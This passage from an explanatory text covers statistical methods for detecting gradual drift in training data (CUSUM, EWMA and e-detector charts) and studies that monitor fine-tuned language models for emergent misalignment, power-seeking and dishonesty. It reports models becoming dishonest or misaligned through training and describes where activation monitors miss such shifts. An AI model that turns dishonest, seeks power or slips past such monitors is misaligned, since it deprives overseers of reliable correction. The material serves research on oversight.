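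The argument for keeping text from before 2022 as a reference is that language models have barely influenced it. If a developer always compares its data with recent text, some of which models wrote, the models' leanings gradually become the standard. Comparing the data with a fixed corpus shows the total change, though someone still has to decide how much of it was legitimate.

A language model cannot reliably make that decision by estimating how public opinion has changed. The six models that Saha and colleagues tested gave similar predictions for different years. In 80 to 87 percent of the pairs where opinion had shifted, the predictions for both years were closer to the same year's survey. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that when GPT-5.5 was asked about national values without a date, its answers best matched surveys that were on average 6.0 years older than each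 country's latest one. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that two other models agreed most with the latest surveys, and suggests that recent human feedback may be the reason. A judge model's estimate of current opinion therefore depends on the model, and may shift when the team replaces it.

Repeated surveys are a better guide because their respondents are people chosen to represent a country. The surveys cover a limited set of questions, however, and appear years apart. Because a web corpus never matched the population, the overseer should compare changes in opinion rather than levels. If support for a policy has risen by 4 points in the surveys and by 15 points in the corpus, public opinion does not explain the other 11.

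## Adding up small changes over many batches

After fixing a reference and choosing a statistic, such as the share of documents on rare subjects, the overseer computes the statistic for each new batch and decides whether to investigate. An ordinary two-sample test suits a single decision. If the overseer repeats it at the 5 percent level on every batch from an unchanged source, a false alarm occurs every 20 batches on average, and there is a 92 percent chance of at least one in 50 batches.

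A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses small shifts. At the 0.27 percent level, false alarms come about once every 370 batches. But if the batch average has moved by half a standard deviation, each batch has only a 0.64 percent chance of raising an alarm. Each test ignores earlier batches, so the evidence from a hundred slightly high batches does not add up.

The overseer could instead pool all the batches so far and test the pool after each delivery. This keeps the earlier evidence, but the false alarms return. With equal batches from an unchanged source, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 19 percent over ten tests and 37 percent over a hundred, and it approaches certainty as testing continues indefinitely. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this problem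 back to the 1940s. It also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

### Run length and delay

Monitoring has no fixed end, so statisticians evaluate it by how many batches pass before an alarm. The *average run length* is the expected number of batches before an alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the expected number of batches between a change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

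Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a limit on this trade-off. If the average run length γ is very long, the shortest possible delay is approximately

ln γ / D,

where D is the average evidence per batch after the change, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. In the earlier "goblin" example, each answer supplied about 0.001 of this evidence. For a normally distributed statistic whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

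An average run length can be misleading because many false alarms come sooner. The software company SigmaXL simulated a chart that averaged about 370 batches before a false alarm, and half of the false alarms came within 255 batches. The length of a run in time also depends on how often batches arrive. A run of 370 batches takes about a year for a supplier that delivers daily and 31 years for a monthly web crawl.

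### Three control charts

A control chart plots one statistic per batch. The three common types all start from

zₜ = (xₜ − μ₀)/σ,

where xₜ is the statistic for batch t, μ₀ is its average in the reference, and σ is its standard deviation from batch to batch when nothing has changed. This is a much smaller unit than the variation between documents. If random sampling is the only source of variation, the average score of 10,000 documents has a standard deviation one hundredth as large as that of a single document. A shift of half a standard deviation on the chart is then only 0.005 standard deviations of the document scores.

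The *Shewhart chart* raises an alarm when zₜ is above 3 or below −3. Walter Shewhart introduced it in 1925 to monitor manufacturing. The chart uses only the latest batch, a weakness that *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls "information loss". The standards organisation ASTM says the chart is not sensitive to shifts smaller than 1.5 standard deviations. Extra rules, such as an alarm after a long run of points on one side of the average, make it more sensitive but cause more false alarms.

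The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, gives recent batches more weight:

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, with E₀ = 0.

If λ is 0.2, the newest batch has a weight of 20 percent, the one before it 16 percent and the next 12.8 percent. The chart raises an alarm when Eₜ is more than L√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ]) from zero. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, this limit settles at 0.98. S. W. Roberts proposed the chart in 1959.

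*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The sum for an increase is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with W₀ = 0,

and the chart raises an alarm when Wₜ exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with −zₜ in place of zₜ, looks for decreases. While nothing has changed, zₜ averages zero, so subtracting k tends to bring the sum back to zero. If the mean rises by more than k, the sum tends to grow.

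The formula comes from the same log-likelihood ratio as the running total in the "goblin" example. For a normal statistic, the evidence from one batch that the mean has risen by δ is

δzₜ − δ²/2 = δ(zₜ − δ/2).

Dividing by δ gives zₜ − k with k = δ/2, which is why *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift the overseer wants to detect. The sum restarts from zero because nobody knows when a change will begin, and evidence from before the change would delay the alarm.

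Among all methods with at least the same average run length before a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest detection delay for the least favourable change date and preceding data. Gary Lorden proved this for very long run lengths in 1971, and George Moustakides proved it exactly in 1986. The proof requires independent observations and exact knowledge of their distributions before and after the change. The result does not cover a corpus that drifts slowly, because such a corpus has no single distribution after the change begins.

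### A series worked by hand

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulates measurements whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. Each measurement could be the average score of one batch. The table tracks the first twelve measurements, using k = 0.5 and h = 5 for CUSUM and λ = 0.2 for EWMA.

| Batch | z | CUSUM calculation | W | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
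| 1 | −1.96 | 0 − 1.96 − 0.5, reset to 0 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0 + 1.24 − 0.5 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.74 + 0.25 − 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 0.49 + 2.14 − 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 2.13 − 0.95 − 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.67 − 0.03 − 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 + 0.50 − 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 | 2.99 | 0.81 |
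| 10 | 1.86 | 2.99 + 1.86 − 0.5 | 4.35 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.35 + 1.14 − 0.5 | 4.98 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 | 5.91 | 1.12 |

Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding. The Shewhart chart never raises an alarm, and its highest point, 2.14, comes before the change. EWMA crosses its limit in batch 10, when the limit is 0.97. CUSUM crosses its limit of 5 in batch 12. On another random series, CUSUM might have been faster.

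The sum also gives a rough date for the change, since it should have been near zero just beforehand. Here it was last at zero in batch 1, so this method dates the change to batch 2, six batches too early. An overseer looking for the cause should therefore search well to either side of the estimated date. The chapter's formula for the size of the shift, k + W/N, where N is the number of batches since the last zero, gives 0.5 + 5.91/11 = 1.04 instead of 1.3.

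### A lasting shift

The same chapter gives average run lengths for all three charts. The first row of the table shows the time to a false alarm, and the other rows show the delay in detecting a lasting shift.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
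| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so an overseer can run both. EWMA performs almost as well as CUSUM here, but Srivastava and Wu found in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* that EWMA is less efficient when the average run length is large.

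Lowering the threshold catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms. According to R Documentation's *xcusum.arl*, reducing h from 5 to 4 shortens the delay for a half-standard-deviation shift to about 27 batches, but also cuts the average run before a false alarm to 168 batches.

Even 38 batches is more than three years of monthly crawls. If sampling is the main source of variation, scoring four times as many documents per batch halves σ. The same shift then equals one standard deviation, and the delay falls from 38 batches to 10. The alarm comes more than two years earlier, after about the same total number of documents has been scored.

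### A slow climb

Now suppose that the mean climbs by d = 0.02 standard deviations per batch. Without noise, zₜ equals dt, and CUSUM stays at zero until the mean reaches k, at batch k/d. After that, the sum is approximately d(t − k/d)²/2. Setting it equal to h gives the time of the alarm:

t = k/d + √(2h/d).

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this is 25 + 22, so CUSUM raises an alarm at about batch 47. On the Shewhart chart, the chance of an alarm rises from 0.27 percent per batch at the start to 0.8 percent at batch 30 and 3.6 percent at batch 60. Multiplying the chances of no alarm in each batch puts the median first alarm at about batch 60. CUSUM is still faster, but by much less than a factor of four.

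CUSUM's advantage shrinks on a slow climb because the early batches carry very little evidence of drift. The evidence in a batch grows with the square of the distance the mean has moved, so the total after T batches is approximately d²T³/6. Half of that total comes from the last fifth of the batches, so CUSUM gains less from adding up batches than it does after a lasting shift, when every batch is equally informative. CUSUM with k = 0.5 also treats the first 25 batches as if there were no drift.

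Noise makes the CUSUM alarm sound earlier. Random high values raise the sum, but low values cannot take it below zero, so the sum is often already positive when the mean passes k. For k = 0.25, h = 8 and a climb of 0.02 per batch, Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists an average of 35.2 batches before the alarm, compared with 41 from the formula without noise.

A smaller k lets the sum start growing sooner, but it requires a higher h to avoid extra false alarms. Knoth also lists run lengths for three one-sided charts, each with a false alarm about every 1,730 batches:

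| Climb per batch (standard deviations) | k = 0.25, h = 9.66 | k = 0.5, h = 5.62 | k = 0.75, h = 3.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 62 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The chart with the smallest k detects slow climbs fastest, but for a climb of 0.001 per batch its delay is only about a sixth shorter than with k = 0.5. The Shewhart chart has a median delay of about 92 batches for a climb of 0.01 per batch, and it gives more false alarms than any of these charts.

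A slower climb takes longer to detect, but the corpus has moved less by the time of the alarm. With k = 0.25, a mean that climbs by 0.01 standard deviations per batch has risen by 0.57 when the alarm comes, and one that climbs by 0.001 has risen by 0.23. A chart can therefore detect even slow drift, provided that μ₀ stays fixed. If μ₀ moved with the data, the mean of zₜ could stay below k indefinitely, and the sum would never build up steadily.

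An overseer who expects a steady trend can also test for one directly. For a climb that begins after batch s, the evidence at the best-fitting slope is

[Σ(i − s)zᵢ]² / [2Σ(i − s)²],

summed over the batches i since s. The formula gives later batches more weight, as it should. The chart computes this for every possible s and raises an alarm when the largest value passes a threshold. This is a *generalised likelihood ratio* chart, and simulations favour it for linear trends when false alarms must be very rare.

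Wang and Xie point out that such methods need more memory and computation as data accumulates. They say a common solution is to keep only a recent window. This isn't necessary for a corpus with one number per batch, since even a thousand batches take very little computation, and a window shorter than the drift would discard useful evidence. CUSUM charts with several values of k are a simpler alternative, and they also respond to nonlinear changes.

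### When the assumptions fail

All these run lengths assume that the overseer knows μ₀ and σ, that zₜ follows a bell curve, and that batches are independent. Training data can violate all three assumptions.

An overseer has to estimate μ₀ from past batches. With 16 of them, the estimate is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation, which has the same effect on the chart as a real shift of that size. For the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4, R Documentation gives an average run length of 74 batches at that shift, compared with 168 when the estimate is exact. False alarms would therefore be more than twice as frequent.

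The usual sampling formula can also make σ much too small. When a subject makes up 10 percent of the source, its share of a random sample of 10,000 documents has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If crawls also visit different sites each time, the standard deviation might be a full point. Shewhart limits based on the formula would then flag 37 percent of batches. The overseer should estimate σ from the variation between actual batches.

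Averages over thousands of documents usually follow a bell curve, but counts of very rare kinds of document do not. SigmaXL simulated strongly skewed data on a CUSUM chart designed to run for an average of 370 points before a false alarm, and the average fell to about 161. A count that averages one document in every four batches would be about as skewed. The overseer can use larger batches, combine several rare kinds into one count, or use the log-likelihood ratio for counts instead of the formula for normally distributed data.

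Dependence between batches can be a bigger problem. Successive crawls revisit many of the same pages, and a supplier may use the same prompts for months. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring batches is φ = 0.5 and halves with each further step. The variance of a long sum is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 3 times what it would be for independent batches. CUSUM's run length falls roughly exponentially as this factor grows, so a chart designed for independent batches would give false alarms many times as often.

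The standard remedy is to predict each batch from the previous one and chart the error, zₜ − φzₜ₋₁. These errors are independent if the model of the dependence between batches is right. But the prediction also includes part of any real change, which makes the change harder to see in the errors. With φ = 0.5, a lasting shift of half a standard deviation produces an average error of only 0.25, or 0.29 of the errors' own standard deviation, so detection takes considerably longer. If the natural variation lasts for dozens of batches, the overseer cannot distinguish it from drift using a short record and needs other evidence about the source.

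### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, introduced a chart that guarantees an average run length without requiring a known distribution or independent batches. An *e-detector* is a statistic M, never negative, for which

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

whenever nothing has changed. Here E means the expected value, and τ is the batch at which the overseer stops, under any rule that uses only the data so far. The expected value of M at that point can't exceed the expected number of batches.

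The overseer raises an alarm at the first batch T in which M reaches a threshold b. Since M is then at least b, the inequality gives b ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T], so the average run length is at least b. Setting b to 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 batches before a false alarm, and the overseer does not need a simulation to find the threshold.

One way to build an e-detector is to imagine betting against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose that x is the share of a batch that supports some policy, and that before any change its expected value, given the earlier batches, is at most 40 percent. A bet that multiplies the stake by

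1 + c(x − 0.40)

cannot make money on average while this holds. If c is at most 2.5, the stake cannot become negative, because x is at least zero. The overseer stakes one new unit on every batch and leaves all earlier winnings in the game, so the total is

Mₜ = [1 + c(xₜ − 0.40)] × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

Before a change, the expected total after t batches is at most t, as the definition requires.

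Suppose the share then rises to 45 percent and stays there. With c = 2, each bet multiplies the stake by 1.10. The total is 1.10 after one batch, 2.31 after two and 3.64 after three, and it passes 1,000 at batch 48. If the overseer knew that the share normally followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the rise would be a shift of five standard deviations. CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would then detect it in about two batches.

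The delay is long because the guarantee has to hold even if the share could jump anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If the overseer can safely assume that the share always stays between 30 and 50 percent, c can be larger. With c = 8, each bet multiplies the stake by 1.40, and the alarm comes at batch 17. Shin and colleagues prove that for some broad classes of distribution, e-detectors can have nearly the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare.

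Researchers tested the e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much for a simple model. They assumed only that no game's points difference would exceed 80, and looked for a rise in the average difference from −1 or less to more than 1. They set the e-detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

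An e-detector still requires the overseer to define what counts as unchanged. If batches vary naturally and the expected share is sometimes 41 percent, the guarantee for a limit of 40 percent does not apply. A limit of 42 percent would allow for this variation, but the detector would respond more slowly to a rise to 45 percent.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that e-detectors give a stronger guarantee than a long average run length, which can still allow many early false alarms. A useless method could raise an alarm on the first batch with probability 1/2 and otherwise wait until batch 2,000. Its average run length would be just over 1,000, but half of its users would get a false alarm on the first batch. With an e-detector, the chance of a false alarm by batch t is at most t/b. If b is 1,000, an unchanged source has at most a 5 percent chance of causing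 an alarm in the first 50 batches.

The full result allows the overseer to choose the monitoring period σ while watching the data:

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b.

Ramdas proved that every alarm rule with this property is equivalent to an e-detector crossing a threshold. Rules that guarantee only the average run length correspond to a larger class, which he calls weak e-detectors. An overseer who wants the stronger guarantee can therefore consider only e-detectors without excluding any suitable rule. But the theorem does not show which e-detectors detect drift quickly. Its general construction sets M to b once an existing alarm rule has raised its alarm, so it cannot help an overseer find a rule.

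### Many charts at once

An overseer who tracks a thousand words or subjects needs a chart for each. If each chart has an average run length of 465 batches, together they will produce about two false alarms per batch. To keep the overall rate to one false alarm in 465 batches, each chart would need an average run length of about 465,000 batches.

This costs less than it may seem, because delay grows with the logarithm of the run length. For CUSUM and a shift of one standard deviation, *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) gives these worst-case average delays:

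| Average run length | Delay in batches |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 14.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the run length adds about 4.5 batches to the detection delay. If one false alarm per 100 batches across all charts is acceptable, going from one chart to 100 independent charts raises the delay from 5.9 to 14.8 batches. For a shift of half a standard deviation, each tenfold increase adds about 18 batches, so each extra chart delays detection much more when the overseer is looking for small changes.

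Shin and colleagues show that the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the overseer can combine charts by averaging them. The guarantee holds even if the charts are strongly related, as those for "goblin" and "goblins" would be. If many charts move together, their average can reach the threshold before most of them would on their own. If only one chart in 100 moves, that chart has to reach 100 times the usual threshold. In the earlier example, where the stake grew by 10 percent per batch, this would take about 48 more batches. The overseer can shorten this delay for the most important charts by giving them more weight, as long as the weights are set in advance.

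### A benchmark with gradual drift

Published comparisons of drift detectors seem much less encouraging than the textbook run lengths. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 methods on seven real datasets, including electricity prices and weather records. They shuffled each dataset to remove any drift, then introduced a change at a random point. In the gradual version, the share of altered examples rose steadily from 0 to 100 percent over 500 to 2,500 examples. A detection counted if it came during this transition or within an equal number of examples after it.

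They altered the data in four ways: dropping many examples of one class, dropping examples with high values of one feature, rearranging the features, or changing the label of one class. *Recall* is the share of changes detected, and *precision* is the share of alarms that were correct. The ranges below cover the four types of gradual change.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 2–17% | 2–13% |
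| EWMA | 1–6% | 0–5% |
| ADWIN, which compares older and newer data | 10–34% | 3–10% |
| GMA, another moving-average chart | 100% | 7–8% |
| SEED, which also compares stretches of data | 19–87% | 9–33% |

GMA caught everything only because it raised so many alarms, and more than nine in ten of them were false. The team tuned each method on the other six datasets before testing it, so poor default settings alone don't explain the low figures for CUSUM and EWMA.

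But most of these detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA, tracked a classifier's errors rather than a property of the data. The classifier also kept learning from each new example, so its errors could fall again before a detector had enough evidence to signal a change. A change that did not make prediction harder might not affect the errors at all. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well CUSUM would work if it tracked the number of rare subjects in each batch against a fixed baseline.

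The benchmark's gradual drift resembles a corpus in which a new generator slowly replaces an old one, because old and new examples appear side by side in both. Cerqueira and colleagues did not test *incremental* drift, in which the whole source changes a little at a time, as when a supplier keeps updating its model. Shuffling also removed the dependence between observations that would cause false alarms in a real corpus.

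*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, another 2026 comparison, ranks EWMA among the best chart-based methods for gradual drift with the same type of classifier. This seems to contradict the earlier result for EWMA, but the paper measures how well the classifier predicts after retraining, not whether the alarms match real changes. A method with many false alarms can do well on that measure if frequent retraining helps the classifier. The measures Cerqueira and colleagues used are more relevant to an overseer who has to investigate each alarm.

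The benchmark's closest equivalent to tail loss is the gradual removal of examples from one class. CUSUM on the classifier's errors detected this change 17 percent of the time. The method that monitored the input features never detected it, although it detected 76 percent of the gradual rearrangements of those features. None of the 14 methods tracked the number of examples in each class, which this change affects directly.

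## Testing a model trained on the data

A test on documents can find only changes in the features it measures. An overseer can instead train one copy of a model on the new batch and another on reference data, then compare the two. This applies the definition of value drift directly. The overseer doesn't have to guess which words or opinions in the text have changed, but still has to guess how the model might have changed in order to choose the test.

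Training adds up influences that are too weak to see in any one example. Let f be a measurable tendency of the model, such as the log probability of an answer that shows some behaviour minus that of a neutral answer, which Ye and colleagues used to guide one of their dataset searches. If training takes a small step of size η to reduce the error ℓᵢ on each example, the total change is approximately

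Δf ≈ −η Σ ∇f · ∇ℓᵢ,

where the gradient ∇ lists how much a quantity changes with each of the model's parameters. Most terms in the sum are tiny, and many cancel. As with the running total for "goblin", a slight lean shared by many examples eventually outweighs the random variation. The formula is accurate only while the total change is small.

The overseer can measure the change by questioning the model or by reading its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and choosing the next token. Questioning measures behaviour directly and works on any model that answers. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, but it takes little compute and can reveal changes that do not appear in the answers.

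Business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and Ye and colleagues write that this was discovered after release. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic dropped that part of the training, which also covered robustness against adversarial agents, from the next model. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, reports that the new model was more honest but did somewhat worse in adversarial situations, probably because of the omission. An earlier test could have caught the problem only if it had included questions about honesty, which are not an obvious choice for business-skills data.

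### Trait-space monitoring

Training on harmful examples in one field can make a model give harmful answers in unrelated fields, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tried to detect it from activations in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and asked the same 30 questions under each prompt. They then averaged the activations for each set of five prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the trait's direction d.

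During training, the team regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations to get h. The product h · d measures the model's position along a trait, and the change in that product since the start of training measures the drift. A program trained on earlier runs used the changes in all seven traits to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6 percent.

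The main test used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three new datasets and three random seeds. This gave 36 training runs and 468 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. Based on their answers, 217 checkpoints were above the 6 percent limit. The monitor missed four of them (1.8 percent) and wrongly flagged five of the other 251 (2.0 percent).

The false-alarm figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from a single dataset of number sequences that barely moved the models, and the rest came from runs that became misaligned at other checkpoints. A fairer test used reckless and careful versions of stories about extreme sports, written for the same prompts. The careful stories moved Llama's activations 72 percent as far as the reckless ones, and Qwen's 65 percent as far, but led to almost no misaligned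 answers. The monitor still wrongly flagged only 0.9 percent of safe checkpoints, because it used the pattern across the seven traits as well as the distance. It missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous ones.

In longer training runs on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, none of the models became misaligned, but an alarm based only on distance along the main direction of drift flagged about 69 percent of checkpoints. Adjusting for the number of training steps removed nearly all of these false alarms.

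The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the change in behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The monitor is therefore useful mainly because it removes the need to generate and judge answers at every checkpoint.

It also depends heavily on calibration. Without recalibration, it missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights, and it missed all of them in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. It never raised an alarm on models already misaligned when training began. This last failure matters most for slow drift, because each model in a series may start from one that has already drifted. As with documents, an overseer needs to compare each model with a fixed early reference as well as with the previous model.

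### CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for smaller amounts of harmful data without choosing traits in advance. The method runs the same 10 to 30 prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and takes the difference between the activations. It then splits this difference into features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as a combination of a few features. Finally, it discards the features associated with writing style and adds up the squares of the rest.

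In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on medical advice, of which between 1 and 20 percent was harmful. The score separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.000) at every share, including 1 percent. A test of the model's answers detected nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5 percent, even with the effect of fine-tuning artificially amplified.

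But that test used only 30 prompts. Finding no harmful answers among 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent, so the result does not establish that behaviour stays unchanged below 7.5 percent. The activation scores of contaminated and clean models differed by 3.28 standard deviations at 1 percent harmful data and by 3.67 at 20 percent. If the score measured the amount of harmful content, twenty times as much should have made a larger difference. Parekh extrapolates to a detection limit of about 0.3 percent with a formula that assumes the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, which these figures contradict. The score might reveal that contamination has occurred, but it could not track a gradual increase because it hardly distinguishes 1 percent from 20 percent.

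The results were weaker in other setups. At 5 percent harmful data, the AUC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained the Qwen model with rank-4 LoRA. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) checks its questions about a model's behaviour the way a laboratory checks a scale, by weighing one object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. The main set has 30 questions, each in six wordings, that test whether the model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task requires. A judge model classifies the answers.

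In the *null test*, every model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. Across 40 models and settings, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero in two cases, about as many as expected by chance. Kaplan states the instrument's resolution, the smallest change it would detect 80 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. This is 2.8 standard errors, or about 3 points for a model that nearly always gives the desired answer and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers vary more. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, since the judge caused only 2 to 16 percent of the noise.

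The null test cannot detect a judge that treats two models' styles differently, because both sets of answers come from the same model. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, but they cancel only if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

For the *known doses*, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table compares each model with a copy trained only on correct advice. Negative numbers mean the model gave the desired answer less often than the copy. The last column shows the power-seeking reading from Nghiem and colleagues' method, as a percentage of its shift with entirely harmful data.

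| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) | Activation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until 90 percent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily, closely following the activation reading. When 75 percent of the advice was harmful, even 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the shift, although the model was usually cut off before it had finished reasoning. This may be because the training answers contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. An overseer who tests a batch this way should therefore run the test with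 reasoning both on and off, and report both results.

Averaging scores across behaviours can hide a shift too. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

Kaplan's activation readings also give some reason to doubt that Parekh's result at 1 percent applies more widely. At 7.5 percent harmful data, four of the five readings Kaplan lists had moved by less than the difference between two training runs with different seeds. The exception was harmlessness, which had moved 23 percent of its full shift. The two methods process activations differently, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but nobody has yet shown such high sensitivity in a model of this size.

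### From harmful examples to acceptable ones

All three studies trained models on examples that a careful reviewer could reject. Kaplan gave a judge model the original answers to 200 of the medical questions, and the judge accepted every correct answer and caught 77 percent of the harmful ones. Filtering with this judge would have reduced the harmful share of a dataset from 25 percent to about 7 percent. When data drifts slowly and every example is acceptable, such a filter has nothing to reject, so the detection rates above do not apply directly to slow drift.

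The principle that training adds up weak influences carries over, as the experiments with survey answers and subliminal learning showed. Kaplan's controls provide further evidence. After training only on correct medical advice, which a reviewer would have had no reason to reject, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower, and that of Qwen with reasoning off was 31 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the Llama figure is close to the smallest difference the test could detect.

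The detectors themselves are less useful for finding drift, because their designers wanted them to ignore harmless training. Parekh's score gave an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, when the added material was a harmless legal persona. This is useful when searching for harmful data, but it means the score can miss drift. Similarly, Nghiem and colleagues rightly treat Alpaca as safe, but in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, training on it shifted a smaller model's stance on immigration. A monitor calibrated to detect misalignment would probably not flag that shift.

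A monitor can also raise false alarms by responding to harmless changes. In Kaplan's experiments, training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, even though the model had not become more self-interested. Training on harmful advice increased that shift by only about half. An overseer can therefore interpret such a reading only by comparing it with the reading from a model trained on the same amount of similar data without the suspected change. For political drift, the overseer would also need a direction for political stance, and training runs with known mixtures of opinion to calibrate it. Nghiem and colleagues' results suggest that such runs are essential, since removing the extreme-sports stories from the calibration data in one test raised the share of missed checkpoints to 68 percent.

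For tail loss, the questions should cover rare subjects, because silent collapse can reduce variety while average performance improves.

### Cost and run-to-run variation

Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds give somewhat different answers, and asking more questions does not remove this variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of s points, detecting a difference of D points takes about

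m = 2 × (2.8 s/D)²

runs on each side, with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. Liu and colleagues found values of s between 1 and 8 points in their experiments on survey answers. With s = 4, detecting a five-point difference takes about ten runs per side, and a two-point difference about 63. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed closely (−12.1 and −12.4 points with entirely harmful data), but most doses had only one run, and the stated resolution does not include variation between runs.

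Testing fine-tuning data this way takes a modest amount of compute. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 2,519 seconds to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on one dataset, using one A100 processor. Twenty such runs would take 14 hours. Pretraining even a small model many times on a large web crawl takes far more compute, so an overseer would have to use a sample of the crawl.

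The same study proposes a way to predict the effect of training on a dataset without doing the training. It averages the activations that the dataset's examples produce in the original model, scales the average, and adds the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions. This took 449 seconds for the same dataset, whose examples looked ordinary but carried a hidden preference for pandas. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o detected the preference. Training raised the share of answers naming the panda from 13.4 to 30.0 percent, and the predicted share was 25.8 percent.

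Its other predictions were less accurate. A dataset favouring Ronald Reagan raised his share from 9.4 to 98.4 percent, when the method had predicted 22.0. The method predicted that New York City's share would rise from 75.8 to 83.0 percent, but it fell to 3.4 after training. The team also reported whichever multiplying factor gave the best result, which an overseer could not choose without knowing the answer. Every example in these datasets came from a biased source. If only one in a hundred did, the average activation would move only a hundredth as far.

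### Small models as stand-ins

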